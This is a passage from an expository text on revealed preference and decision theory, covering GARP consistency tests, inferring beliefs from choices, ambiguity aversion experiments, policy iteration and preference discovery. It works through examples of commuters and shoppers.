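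Another solution is to ask people what they believe. If Leo says he thinks forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain, the observer can infer that the bus is probably worth more to him than 0.7. Economists who want to rely only on choices can't use his answer, but without it they may have to guess what he believes.

An observer can also ask people to rank imaginary lotteries with known probabilities, in which each prize comes with a state of the world. Someone might compare a 30% chance of being ill with £10,000 and a 70% chance of being healthy with £5,000 against the same chances with the sums swapped. Since the lottery fixes the probabilities, her answers show how much money is worth to her in each state. The observer can then work out the probabilities behind her ordinary choices, such as how much insurance she buys. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) proves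 that this method identifies a unique set of probabilities for the states that matter to her, if her preferences over the lotteries and her ordinary preferences both satisfy the usual axioms and agree on the ranking of prizes within each state.

Some methods that use hypothetical probabilities don't work. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) examines a system by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind that relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, and finds that it doesn't guarantee a unique subjective probability.

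Choices can reveal more about beliefs when the person can influence the event. Suppose a student thinks she has a 50% chance of passing an exam if she doesn't study and an 80% chance if she does. If she never studied, an observer could reproduce her choices by assuming she believes she has a 25% chance of passing, doubling the value of everything she receives if she passes, and cutting the value of everything she receives if she fails by a third. But with the same changes in value, reproducing her choices when she studies would require a 40% chance of passing and a 30% chance of failing. These don't add up to 100%, so this alternative model fails.

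Leo can't influence the weather, so this method wouldn't help with him. Some economists have argued that the method is the only way to identify beliefs from choices alone. Baccelli disagrees and argues that the problem is less severe for people who don't maximise expected utility.

### Testing whether one set of beliefs fits

All these methods assume that the person has a single set of probabilities. Observers can test this assumption using the person's purchases, much as they use GARP to test for a single ranking. The goods are tickets that each pay out only in a particular state, and the person buys them without knowing which state will occur.

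Suppose Nora buys tickets that each pay £5, some if it rains next Sunday and others if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost £2 and dry tickets £1, she buys six rain tickets and four dry ones for £16. Later, with no new information about the weather, rain tickets cost £1 and dry tickets £2, and she buys two rain tickets and three dry ones for £8. Her purchases satisfy GARP, because the first bundle would have cost £14 on the second occasion.

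However, no single probability of rain fits both purchases. On the first occasion she could have bought four rain tickets and six dry ones for £14. If she thought rain was no more likely than dry weather, this bet would have been at least as good and £2 cheaper. She must therefore have thought rain was more likely. On the second occasion she could have bought three rain tickets and two dry ones for £7, so by the same reasoning she must have thought dry weather was more likely.

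*New developments in revealed preference theory* describes a general test by Echenique and Saito for people who are averse to risk, meaning that each extra pound is worth less to them than the one before, or at least no more. At the best bundle, provided she buys some of each ticket,

(probability of rain × value of an extra pound if it rains) / (probability of dry weather × value of an extra pound if it's dry) = price of a rain ticket / price of a dry ticket.

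A single purchase can't violate this condition, because a buyer who wants more of the expensive ticket may think it is more likely to pay out. The test therefore combines purchases so that the unknown probabilities cancel out. On both occasions, Nora bought more of the ticket that cost twice as much, so the price of that ticket divided by the price of the other is 2. The rain ticket's price is on top in one ratio and the dry-weather ticket's price is on top in the other, so multiplying the ratios removes the probabilities. For a risk-averse person with a single set of beliefs, the product can't be more than 1, but Nora's is 4.

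The test still assumes that money is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, a utility function that varied with the weather could fit Nora's purchases.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, used this approach with students and a general sample of American adults. Participants bet on coloured balls or simulated share prices without knowing the probabilities. A computer then looked for probabilities and values of an extra pound that satisfied the condition for every purchase. Most participants satisfied GARP, but the vast majority did not fit expected utility with any set of probabilities. They tended to buy less in states where tickets were expensive, but their purchases didn't respond to prices strongly enough.

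One possible explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of betting on unknown probabilities that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. Suppose a bag contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on red than on yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because black and yellow would each need a chance below 1/3, but together they have a 2/3 chance.

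In maxmin expected utility, a popular model of ambiguity aversion, a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each bet by the set that makes it look worst. Echenique and colleagues found only one participant across all their samples whose choices fitted this model but not ordinary expected utility.

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about models of ambiguity. They reanalysed an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three kinds of ticket. Participants knew that one state had a 1/3 chance and that the other two had a 2/3 chance between them, but not how that 2/3 was divided. Dembo and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical experiment in which 168 people knew that each state had a 1/3 chance.

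The study adapted the CCEI to score how well each model fitted each person's choices. None of the 154 people fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 20 satisfied GARP. But not knowing the probabilities didn't seem to make people less consistent, since scores for both GARP and expected utility were about the same either way. For the GARP scores, the median shortfall from 1 was 0.036 with unknown probabilities and 0.032 with known ones.

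The table shows how many people scored above 0.9 under each model with unknown probabilities. All the models treat the two uncertain states alike.

| Model | People scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a 1/3 chance for every state | 28.6% |
| A 1/3 chance for every state, but not necessarily expected utility | 44.8% |
| A weighted average of the worst and best cases | 39.6% |
| Any model that respects the known probabilities, including models with several sets of beliefs | 68.2% |

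The last model is the most flexible, so it can't score lower than the others. To check whether its advantage came only from this flexibility, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who gave every state a 1/3 chance but made random errors. The flexible model raised the scores of real participants more than those of simulated ones, which suggests that many real participants were reacting to the unknown probabilities. One participant almost always bought nearly equal numbers of tickets for the two uncertain states, and so avoided depending on the unknown odds. This participant scored 0.66 under expected utility and 0.93 under the flexible model.

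Dembo and colleagues also tried other probabilities for the two uncertain states, but on average none fitted noticeably better than 1/3 each. So for most participants, the observer's problem was not a wrong guess about a single set of beliefs.

The two studies may reach different conclusions partly because their methods differ. Dembo and colleagues test a broader range of models and don't assume that people are averse to risk. In both studies, though, expected utility with a single set of probabilities is at best an approximation for most people.

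Allowing several sets of beliefs also creates a new version of the identification problem. Suppose someone gives a weight of 1/2 to the worse of the two uncertain results and 1/6 to the better one. She may consider every possible division of the 2/3 chance and put three-quarters of the weight on the worst case, or she may think that each uncertain state has a chance of between 1/6 and 1/2 and consider only the worst case. Her choices would be the same either way, as Dembo and colleagues note.

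### Inferring beliefs, preferences and biases together

When several explanations fit a person's behaviour, an observer can still work out which are more probable. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) do this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, using a computer model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and possible biases together.

Each possible explanation specifies what the person wants, what she believes, how randomly she chooses and how she treats the future. She may be time-inconsistent. For example, she may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives. A time-inconsistent person may be naive and fail to foresee this change, or sophisticated and plan around it. For each explanation, the computer calculates how likely the observed actions would be. It multiplies this likelihood by the explanation's prior probability,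 which is how plausible the explanation was before anyone saw the actions. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all the explanations.

In one example, a woman looking for somewhere to eat ends up at a vegetarian café. The shortest route there passes a doughnut shop, but she takes a longer one. There is also a noodle shop, which is closed. She may have wanted to avoid the temptation of doughnuts. Or she may have been heading for the noodle shop, believing it was open, and settled for the café when she found that it wasn't.

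The model infers her beliefs and preferences together. If she was confident the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, since otherwise she wouldn't have gone that way, but if she knew it was closed, her route isn't evidence of how much she likes them. An observer who assumed she knew everything about the shops would miss the first possibility.

Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same route in their own words. The three most common kinds of explanation were the three that the model rated highest, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above avoiding temptation. In another test, the person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she really preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. A model without time inconsistency would infer that she preferred doughnuts. These percentages are not far above half,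 and matching people's guesses doesn't prove that the model is right. The model also includes only the biases that its designers chose, so an unknown kind of irrationality could still lead to wrong inferences.

Suppose an observer applies the same method to Leo, initially thinking that he is equally likely to trust the forecast or to halve it, and that the bus is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. If Leo trusts the forecast, his choices fit values from 0.5 to 0.7, which have a prior probability of 0.2. If he halves it, they fit values from 0.75 to 0.85, which have a prior probability of 0.1. The observer should therefore conclude that Leo is twice as likely to trust the forecast as to halve it.

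This conclusion depends on the prior as much as on Leo's choices. Suppose the observer had first learned that Leo hates arriving at work out of breath, and so had started with a uniform prior from 0.7 to 1 for the bus's value to him. From the same two choices, the observer would then conclude that Leo almost certainly halves the forecast.

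## Testing a new behaviour before adopting it

An observer who has a record of someone's choices can check a proposed behaviour before the person adopts it. If the choices are purchases at known prices, the observer can add the proposed purchases to the record and check whether it is still consistent. If the choices have uncertain results, the observer can calculate the proposed behaviour's expected utility under every combination of preferences and beliefs that fits the record.

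### Adding the proposed choice to the record

Nora's record has three purchases of rice and lentils: A = (6,4) at prices (1,1), B = (4,3) at prices (1,2), and C = (2,5) at prices (2,1). She now plans to spend £7 a week on the two foods, and both cost £1 a kilogram again. The observer treats her plan as a fourth purchase and tests whether all four satisfy GARP.

At the new prices A would cost £10, which is more than she plans to spend, but B and C would each cost exactly £7. Whatever she buys for £7 is therefore revealed preferred to both B and C. Her plan violates GARP if it would have been strictly cheaper than B on the trip when she bought B, or strictly cheaper than C on the trip when she bought C. If she buys r kilograms of rice and 7 − r of lentils, the plan would have cost

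- r + 2(7 − r) = 14 − r on the trip when she spent £10 on B, which is less than £10 if r is more than 4
- 2r + (7 − r) = 7 + r on the trip when she spent £9 on C, which is less than £9 if r is less than 2.

So a plan passes if it contains between 2 and 4 kilograms of rice.

| Plan | Cost when she spent £10 on B | Cost when she spent £9 on C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,6) | £13 | £8 | fails |
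| (2,5) | £12 | £9 | passes |
| (3,4) | £11 | £10 | passes |
| (4,3) | £10 | £11 | passes |
| (5,2) | £9 | £12 | fails |

Nora chose C when (1,6) was £1 cheaper than C, so she prefers C to (1,6). She could afford C again with £7 at the new prices, so the plan to buy (1,6) fails.

This is a demanding test, because a random plan would pass only two times in seven. With £10 to spend at the same prices, every plan except spending it all on rice would pass, so she would learn almost nothing from a pass. Passing also gets easier with more goods. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) finds that, for a fixed number of purchases, GARP's restrictions shrink exponentially towards nothing as the number of goods grows. A plan for a whole supermarket trolley could therefore pass almost regardless of what was in it.

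An observer who looked only at the CCEI would miss the problem with (1,6). C costs exactly the £7 that Nora plans to spend, so any cut in that budget removes the contradiction, and the CCEI stays at 1. Andrews warns about ties like this. The money pump index detects the contradiction, with a value of 1/16, because swapping the two purchases would save £1 out of £16.

A bundle that fails the test at one set of prices may pass at another. If rice cost £3 and lentils £1, Nora could buy (1,6) for £9 without contradicting herself, because all three of her earlier bundles would cost more. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, study what past choices imply about options a person has never chosen. They note that if a person's record is consistent, then for any bundle there are prices at which the person could choose it and stay consistent.

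A behaviour usually covers several situations, and the observer has to test all its choices together. Suppose Nora plans to buy C for £19 when rice costs £2 and lentils £3, and B for £18 when rice costs £3 and lentils £2. Each purchase passes if the observer tests it separately against the record. But B would cost £17 in the first case and C £16 in the second, so the two purchases contradict each other. Chambers and Echenique give a similar example with two ways of dividing goods between two people. Either division could be efficient given the record, but no single pair of utility functions makes both efficient.

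If the old record already violates GARP, every plan will fail, because adding a purchase can't remove the violation. The observer can instead check whether the plan lowers the record's consistency score, or use a model that allows for some error. *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model* (2020) calculates bounds on what a person would buy at new prices if her choices may depart from the model by a chosen amount. This amount must be large enough to account for the choices already in the record. An observer unsure of the amount can try several values and see how the bounds change.

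For bets, the observer can replace GARP with Echenique and Saito's stricter test, which Andrews also proposes for checking the choices of AI systems. If the observer had tested Nora's second purchase of weather tickets before she made it, it would have passed GARP but failed the stricter test, because no single probability of rain fits both of her purchases.

### What past choices imply about other options

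A pass shows only that some utility function makes the plan the best choice on its budget. To compare the plan with a particular alternative, the observer needs to know whether all the fitting utility functions rank the two the same way.

Varian developed a way to use the record to sort other bundles into those known to be better than a given bundle, those known to be worse, and those that could be either. An indifference curve joins bundles that a person likes equally, and any such curve through the given bundle must run between the edges of the better and worse groups. Crawford and De Rock explain that these bounds don't depend on the prices at which the person would buy the given bundle.

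For Nora, A and C are both better than the bundle (1,6), since she bought each of them when (1,6) was cheaper. If she likes a mixture of bundles at least as much as the worst bundle in it, then (4,4.5), which is halfway between A and C, is also better than (1,6). So is any bundle that contains more of both foods than a mixture of A and C.

To find which bundles are worse than (1,6), the observer works out the prices at which Nora could choose (1,6) without contradicting herself. Rice would have to cost more than lentils, because otherwise she could afford C. At those prices, (0,7) is cheaper than (1,6), because it replaces a kilogram of rice with a kilogram of lentils. So (0,7) must be worse than (1,6). B could be better or worse.

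The bounds can be far apart when the record is short, but they get closer as the observer sees more purchases at different prices. Crawford and De Rock report that combining the bounds with estimates of how spending changes with income can tighten them dramatically. The observer can also use the same reasoning to forecast purchases. If Nora is consistent and spends £7 at the new prices, the observer can predict that she will buy between 2 and 4 kilograms of rice, but not the exact amount.

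Chambers and Echenique ask when every concave, increasing utility function that fits the record ranks one bundle above another, even if the person has never bought either. They prove that this happens exactly when the first bundle "strictly bests" the second, which means that:

1. The first bundle is a mixture of bundles that the record shows to be at least as good as either the first bundle or the second.
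2. At least one bundle in the mixture is at least as good as the second.
3. At least one of these comparisons is strict.

For example, Nora has never bought (3,4) or (4,1). The first is half of B plus half of C. She spent £10 on B when (4,1) would have cost £6, so she strictly prefers B to (4,1). She spent £9 on C when (4,1) would also have cost £9, so C is at least as good as (4,1). A concave utility function gives a mixture at least the average of its ingredients' utilities, so

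u(3,4) ≥ ½u(B) + ½u(C) > u(4,1).

The observer can therefore recommend (3,4) over (4,1) without choosing a utility function. If no such mixture exists, at least one fitting function doesn't rank the first bundle higher, so the condition covers every comparison on which these functions agree. Chambers and Echenique acknowledge that many pairs remain unranked in practice.

These comparisons assume that Nora likes mixtures, which we can't test from her purchases. If she were like the shopper who values 10 kilograms of either food more than 5 kilograms of each, (3,4) could be worse for her than both B and C. Without assuming that she likes mixtures, we can't use her record to rank (3,4) above (4,1).

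The method also works for plans that affect several people. Suppose Nora and a flatmate want to divide some groceries, and the observer has a consistent record for each of them. A division is efficient if no other division would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Chambers and Echenique prove that a division is efficient for at least some utility functions that fit the records, unless the two records alone show that another division is at least as good for both people and better for one. The 2025 version also gives bounds on how inefficient a division is.

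An observer with data on many people but few choices from each may still be able to predict average behaviour. *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (2022) illustrates a method by Kitamura and Stoye with two budget lines, each with three segments. Of the nine ways to choose one segment from each line, two are inconsistent, which leaves seven types of consistent consumer. A third budget line, also with three segments, gives each type three possible new choices, some of which are inconsistent with the old ones. A computer then finds the mixtures of consistent types that reproduce the observed purchases, and from these calculates the highest and lowest possible average demand on the new line. These bounds apply to the group's average, so Nora's own purchases could lie outside them.

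### Comparing expected utilities

Leo, the commuter who chooses between cycling and the bus, doesn't know whether it will rain, so the observer needs a preference-belief model. A dry ride is worth 1 to him and a wet ride 0. His two past choices imply that the bus is worth between 0.5 and 0.7 if he trusts the forecast, and between 0.75 and 0.85 if he halves the forecast chance of rain.

Suppose he has to decide at the start of a month whether to cycle every day or take the bus every day, and reliable figures show what share of the days will be rainy. The observer compares the expected utility of cycling with every value of the bus that fits his record. There are three possible verdicts:

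- **Adopt** if cycling is better under every model that fits.
- **Reject** if cycling is worse under every model that fits.
- **Undecided** if the models disagree.

| Rainy days | Value of cycling | Verdict if he trusts forecasts | Verdict if he halves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | adopt | undecided |
| 40% | 0.6 | undecided | reject |
| 60% | 0.4 | reject | reject |

An observer who doesn't know which reading of Leo's beliefs is right has to include the models from both. The verdict is then clear at 60% but undecided at 20% and 40%.

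An undecided verdict can still be useful because it limits how large the possible gain or loss could be. If 40% of days are rainy and Leo trusts forecasts, cycling could be better or worse than the bus by at most 0.1 a day. Over 20 working days, that is at most the difference between two dry rides and two wet ones, which may be too small to matter. If 35% of days were rainy, cycling would be worth 0.65. It could be better than the bus by up to 0.15 a day or worse by up to 0.05, so someone who wanted to minimise the largest possible loss would cycle.

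The observer can also look for a choice that would settle the question. If Leo trusts forecasts and cycles on a morning with a 40% chance of rain, the bus can't be worth more than 0.6 to him. Cycling for a month with rain on 40% of days would then be at least as good as taking the bus.

The verdict also depends on which alternative the rule is compared with. Suppose 4 of the 20 working days have an 80% chance of rain and the other 16 have a 5% chance, which makes 20% on average. Cycling every day is worth 16 points. If Leo trusts the forecast and can check it each morning, he could cycle on the 16 drier days, for 15.2 points, and take the bus on the other 4, for between 2 and 2.8 points, which makes at least 17.2 in total. Cycling every day is better than taking the bus every day, but worse than continuing to check the forecast.

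### How much data is enough

With more choices, more of these verdicts should be clear, but the fitted preferences won't necessarily get closer to the true ones. Suppose Nora always prefers more rice, and an observer offers her pairs of amounts between 0 and 1 kilogram. If the smallest amount offered is 10 grams, her choices fit a utility function that starts at 1 for no rice, falls to 0 at 5 grams, and then rises steadily back to 1 at a kilogram. Under this function, having no rice is as good as having a kilogram. Offering smaller amounts would push the dip closer to zero, but no finite number of choices would rule out such a dip.

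This example comes from *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2020) by Chambers, Echenique and Lambert. An earlier version, *Preference Identification* (2017), proves a more general result. Whatever continuous preferences a person has, an observer could fit a continuous preference perfectly to each larger set of their choices, and the fitted preferences could still approach total indifference among all the options.

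A utility function can rank every amount of rice in the record correctly but swing between very high and very low values in the gaps between those amounts. Recording more choices narrows the gaps, but the function can still swing inside them. If it does, every amount eventually has both very good and very bad amounts right next to it, so the fitted preference no longer distinguishes between parts of the range.

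Three conditions prevent this:

1. **Varied choices.** The options offered must eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the observer must eventually see a choice between every pair of them.
2. **No thick bands of indifference.** Whenever one option is at least as good as another, there must be options very close to the two for which the preference is strict.
3. **A closed set of candidate preferences.** If a series of preferences in the set approaches some limit, the limit must also be in the set.

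Under these conditions and some technical assumptions about the options, any series of preferences from the set that fits the growing record approaches the same limit. If the set contains the person's true preference and she chooses according to it, the limit is that preference.

For purchases, varied choices are enough if we assume that Nora prefers more of everything and that her preferences are continuous. If she picks basket A over basket B, she must also prefer any basket with more of every food than A to any basket with less of every food than B. Each choice therefore settles a whole range of other comparisons, so her preferences can't vary wildly between the choices we observe. We can't assume that more is better for every kind of option. *Preference Identification* gives the example of assigning children to schools, where families needn't agree on which school is better.

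Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2021), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, study purchases at many different prices. If Nora strictly prefers one basket to another, enough purchases will reveal it. But however many purchases the observer has, some other pairs of baskets will remain unranked. So an observer can expect to be able to compare two particular plans eventually, but not to rank every possible plan.

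Kübler and colleagues also show that an observer who has seen enough of a person's purchases can predict what that person will buy on any new budget, to within any chosen margin. They assume that prices eventually cover every combination, that the person strictly prefers mixtures, and that the gap between two nearby indifference curves varies only by a limited amount from place to place. No finite record can test the last two assumptions, and the condition on prices is hard to meet in ordinary shopping.

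When people make mistakes, there may be no preference that fits all their recorded choices, so Chambers, Echenique and Lambert choose the one that fits the most. They assume that the observer picks pairs of options at random and that the person is more likely to choose the option she prefers, unless she is indifferent. The estimate then approaches her true preference as the record grows, even if the observer doesn't know how often she makes mistakes.

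They also give a limit on how many choices this takes. For a chosen margin of error, let r be the smallest amount by which her choices are more likely to agree with her true preference than with any preference outside that margin. Let δ be the acceptable risk that the estimate falls outside the margin. The number of choices needed grows no faster than

(1/r²) × ln(1/δ).

Halving r quadruples the limit, while cutting the risk from 10% to 1% only doubles it. The formula applies only if the set of candidate preferences isn't too flexible. For some number of pairs, there must be patterns of answers that no preference in the set could produce. The preferences that expected utility allows meet this condition.

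Recovering a ranking doesn't always mean recovering the utility numbers behind it. *Recovering utility* (2023) argues that a unique utility representation for each preference, as in Savage's theorem, isn't enough to recover the utility from finite data. But when someone maximises subjective expected utility and values each prize the same in every state, an observer who can recover their preferences can also recover their beliefs and utilities.

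### Whether consistency helps with prediction

Testing a plan against the record assumes that a person's future choices will fit the same ranking as her past ones. Most people's long records violate GARP, so this assumption may not be useful. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) tested the assumption with Chronos-2, an Amazon AI model that predicts how series of numbers will continue.

They trained the model further on the purchases of artificial shoppers, from a set of 50,000. A program drew each purchase at random and kept it only if adding it to that shopper's record didn't violate GARP, the same test used on Nora's £7 plan.

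Aguiar and Kashaev then used the model to predict real choices by the 154 people in Ahn and colleagues' experiment, who chose among three kinds of ticket. The model's inputs were 35 of each person's choices and the prices that person would face next. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles, so lower numbers are better.

| Number of choices predicted | Random choices | Original Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 with GARP training | Reduction in error from GARP training |
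|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The training helped even though few participants satisfied GARP. When the model predicted ten choices, its forecasts improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. People with a higher CCEI were generally easier to predict, but the correlation of 0.46 was too weak to identify in advance whom the training would help.

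It is less clear how much of the improvement came from GARP itself. The artificial shoppers divided a budget of 100 among three goods, as the participants did, and their prices followed a similar pattern, so the model may have improved partly by learning how such budgets work. Separating the two effects would require training another copy on shoppers who have the same budgets and prices but often violate GARP, which Aguiar and Kashaev didn't do.

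### When the tests mislead

A new behaviour may lead to results that the record doesn't contain. Suppose the month when Leo plans to cycle has 70% dry days, 20% wet days and 10% icy days, and he has never cycled on ice. If an icy ride is worth x to him, cycling has an expected utility of

0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × x = 0.7 + 0.1x.

If he trusts forecasts, the bus is worth at most 0.7. If an icy ride is better than a wet one, x is above 0 and the verdict is "adopt". But if the risk of a serious fall makes an icy ride worth less than −2, cycling is worth less than 0.5 and the verdict is "reject". His past choices don't reveal x. An observer who treated icy rides as ordinary dry ones would calculate an expected utility of 0.8 for cycling and recommend it with unjustified confidence.

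New goods cause the same problem for purchases. If a shop has always sold chickpeas and Nora has never bought them, her record contains some evidence about how much she wants them, but it contains none if the shop has only just started selling them. She could buy a small amount, or try one icy ride somewhere safe, before committing to a month of chickpeas or of riding on ice.

False beliefs can also change the verdict. Suppose Leo halves the forecast chance of rain but the forecasts are accurate. In a month with rain on 20% of days, he expects rain on only 10%, so he thinks cycling is worth 0.9, more than any value of the bus that fits his choices. By his beliefs, he should adopt the plan. With the correct figure, cycling is worth 0.8 and the verdict is undecided. In a month with rain on 40% of days, the verdict is undecided by his beliefs but "reject" with the correct figure.

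The observer should therefore use Leo's own beliefs to infer his preferences from his past choices, and the most accurate probabilities available to judge the new behaviour. An observer who used the accurate probabilities for both would misread Leo's preferences, because he didn't have those probabilities in mind when he chose. To predict what Leo will do, the observer should use Leo's beliefs for both steps.

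When a new plan fails the test, the mistake may be in the old behaviour. Nora's plan to buy (1,6) failed GARP, but the failure showed only that the plan conflicted with her purchase of C. Suppose she bought C because she misread a price. Without that purchase, the only limit left is that she should buy at most 4 kilograms of rice, and (1,6) passes.

Before rejecting a plan, the observer should therefore find the past choices that conflict with it and ask whether the person still stands by them. The observer needs a reason other than the conflict itself to discard a choice, such as evidence that the person was in a hurry or repeating a habit, because otherwise any plan could pass the test.

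Expected utility calculations have a stronger bias towards the old behaviour, because it is the best option under the fitted utilities unless the probabilities change. Suppose Leo has been halving the forecast chance of rain and then learns that the forecasts are accurate. If a plan to take the bus when the chance of rain is 30% is better under every model that fits his past behaviour, he should adopt it, even though it contradicts what he did before.

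Looking for the preference under which the fewest choices count as mistakes can help when a person makes only occasional errors. If one old purchase conflicts with several later ones that agree with each other, this method will usually treat the old one as the mistake. But it relies on the person being right more often than wrong in each kind of choice. If Nora has bought the wrong lunch out of habit a hundred times and compared the options carefully once, the method will usually treat the careful choice as the mistake.

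## Revising habits repeatedly

A person who has tested and adopted one new behaviour can go on to test another. Each round has five steps:

1. Infer preferences and beliefs from present habits.
2. Propose a change and test it.
3. Adopt the change if it passes.
4. Keep it up until it becomes a habit.
5. Infer preferences and beliefs again from the longer record.

If every round of revision made the person a little better off, many small changes could add up to a large improvement. One mathematical method for improving behaviour in rounds guarantees a gain each time, but only under conditions that real habits often don't meet.

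### Policy iteration

The engineer Ronald Howard published the method, called policy iteration, in 1960. It applies when today's action affects tomorrow's situation as well as today's utility.

Suppose another commuter, Ines, takes the bus every day, which is worth 0.6 a day to her. Cycling is worth 0.5 a day when she is unfit and 0.8 when she is fit. For simplicity, cycling today makes her fit tomorrow, and taking the bus makes her unfit. She gives each day 90% of the weight of the day before. Always taking the bus is then worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 and so on, which adds up to 6.

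To look for an improvement, Ines considers doing something different once and then returning to her old behaviour:

value of trying an action once = its utility today + 0.9 × value of the old behaviour from tomorrow

Cycling once when unfit is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9, which is less than 6. Cycling once when fit is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.2, which is more than 6. So her second behaviour is to take the bus when unfit and cycle when fit. Under this behaviour, being fit is worth 8. Cycling once when unfit is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7, so her third behaviour is to cycle every day.

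| Behaviour | Value if she starts unfit | Value if she starts fit |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the bus | 6 | 6 |
| Take the bus when unfit, cycle when fit | 6 | 8 |
| Always cycle | 7.7 | 8 |

Taking the bus once would now be worth only 0.6 + 0.9 × 7.7 = 7.53, so she has no further improvement to make.

The policy improvement theorem explains why the numbers in each column never fall. Suppose that in every situation, following a new behaviour once and then returning to the old one is at least as good as always following the old one. Then always following the new behaviour is also at least as good in every situation.

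To see why, suppose Ines tries the new behaviour for a day and plans to go back to the old one tomorrow. By assumption, she loses nothing. The next day, she can put off going back for another day, and for the same reason she loses nothing. She can repeat this every day, so she loses nothing by never going back. If there are finitely many situations and actions, there are finitely many behaviours, so the improvements must eventually stop at a behaviour that no other can beat.

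The theorem requires a correct model of the world. If cycling never made Ines fitter, cycling every day would be worth only 5, and the method would have led her to a worse behaviour than her original one.

It also requires the utility function to stay the same in every round. Suppose Nora spends her evenings reading. She rates reading 2, television dramas 3 and short videos 1, so switching to dramas passes the test. After a year she is tired of dramas and rates reading 3, short videos 2 and dramas 1. A friend suggests short videos, and they pass too. Each change was an improvement by her preferences at the time, but together they took her from reading to short videos, which she rated below reading both times.

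A model fitted to a habit always ranks that habit first, so each round of revision also needs input from outside the habit, such as a corrected belief, a new option or some deliberate choices that conflict with it.

### Advice is not evidence

The loop can also go wrong when an observer treats a choice as evidence for the model that recommended it. If Leo trusts the forecast, his two original choices imply that the bus is worth between 0.5 and 0.7 to him. Suppose an app advises him using the midpoint, 0.6. When the forecast gives a 38% chance of rain, cycling is worth 0.62, so the app tells him to cycle, and he does.

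If the app records this as an ordinary choice, it will infer that the bus is worth at most 0.62. But Leo was following the app's advice, and would have cycled even if the bus were worth 0.68. The table shows what happens if the app keeps recording advised choices as ordinary ones, each time using the midpoint of the new range.

| Chance of rain | Value of cycling | App's estimate for the bus | New range for the bus |
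|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 42% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| 44% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.56 |

After three rides the range is less than a third as wide, although the app has learned nothing about Leo's preferences. If the bus is worth 0.68 to him, the range no longer includes that value, and the third ride left him 0.12 worse off.

A choice is evidence about Leo's preferences only if he would have been less likely to make it with different preferences. Suppose an observer thinks the bus is equally likely to be worth more or less than 0.62. If Leo always follows advice he agrees with and ignores half the advice he disagrees with, his ride at 38% should raise the observer's probability that the bus is worth less than 0.62 from 50% to 67%. If he had taken the bus instead, the observer could be sure it was worth more than 0.62.

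The record should therefore note which choices followed advice. The app could also stay silent on randomly chosen mornings and learn from what Leo does then. It will learn less even from those mornings once cycling has become automatic.

### Options that nobody has tried

A person can also get stuck because she never tries something she would like. Suppose the bus is worth 6 to Nora, and she thinks the new tram is equally likely to be worth 3 or 8. The tram's expected utility is 5.5, so a test based only on tomorrow's journey rejects it.

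But she would find out which it is by taking the tram once. If it is worth 8 she can keep taking it, and if it is worth 3 she can go back to the bus, so each later morning has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. Over 20 mornings, trying the tram first has an expected utility of 5.5 + 19 × 7 = 138.5, compared with 120 for always taking the bus. She won't correct her mistake if she only ever takes the bus.

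Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, studied how often people get stuck like this. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, 646 online workers in the United States had a budget to spend on bread and ten imaginary fruits. Bread was always available and worth 65 points a unit. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants started with only a guess at that value, which could be wrong by up to 25 points for some people and 49 for others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. On average, each fruit was available in only a quarter or half of the rounds.

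Only 16% of participants with 10 rounds tried everything, compared with 50% of those with 20. Even with 20 rounds, about 42% left at least one fruit that was better than bread untried, and 75% tried nothing new in the last five rounds.

Participants also became too pessimistic. After 20 rounds, their guesses about untried fruits were on average 15 points too low. People who overestimated a fruit usually bought it and discovered their mistake, but people who underestimated a fruit tended not to buy it, so they never learned that they were wrong.

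Participants lost little in this experiment, earning about 95% of the possible points in the last of the 20 rounds. Some of the loss came from simple mistakes, as people sometimes bought a fruit they knew was worse than another on offer. But no fruit was worth over 15 points more than bread, and Delaney and colleagues expect larger losses with jobs and houses, which matter more and are harder to sample.

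Choices became more stable over time, but stable choices may only mean that a person has stopped experimenting. An observer who saw only the last few rounds could easily mistake fruits that people had never tried for fruits they disliked.

### Testing for preference discovery

People who are still discovering what they like may make contradictory choices without being irrational. In *Revealing preference discovery*, Ferreira and Gravel (2024) use the order of choices to distinguish such discovery from ordinary inconsistency. The table adapts their example of travellers trying Indian food for the first time.

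| Meal | First traveller | Second traveller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | paneer, from dahl, paneer and dosa | paneer, from paneer and dosa |
| 2 | dahl, from dahl and paneer | dahl, from dahl and dosa |
| 3 | paneer, from paneer and dosa | paneer, from dahl, paneer and dosa |
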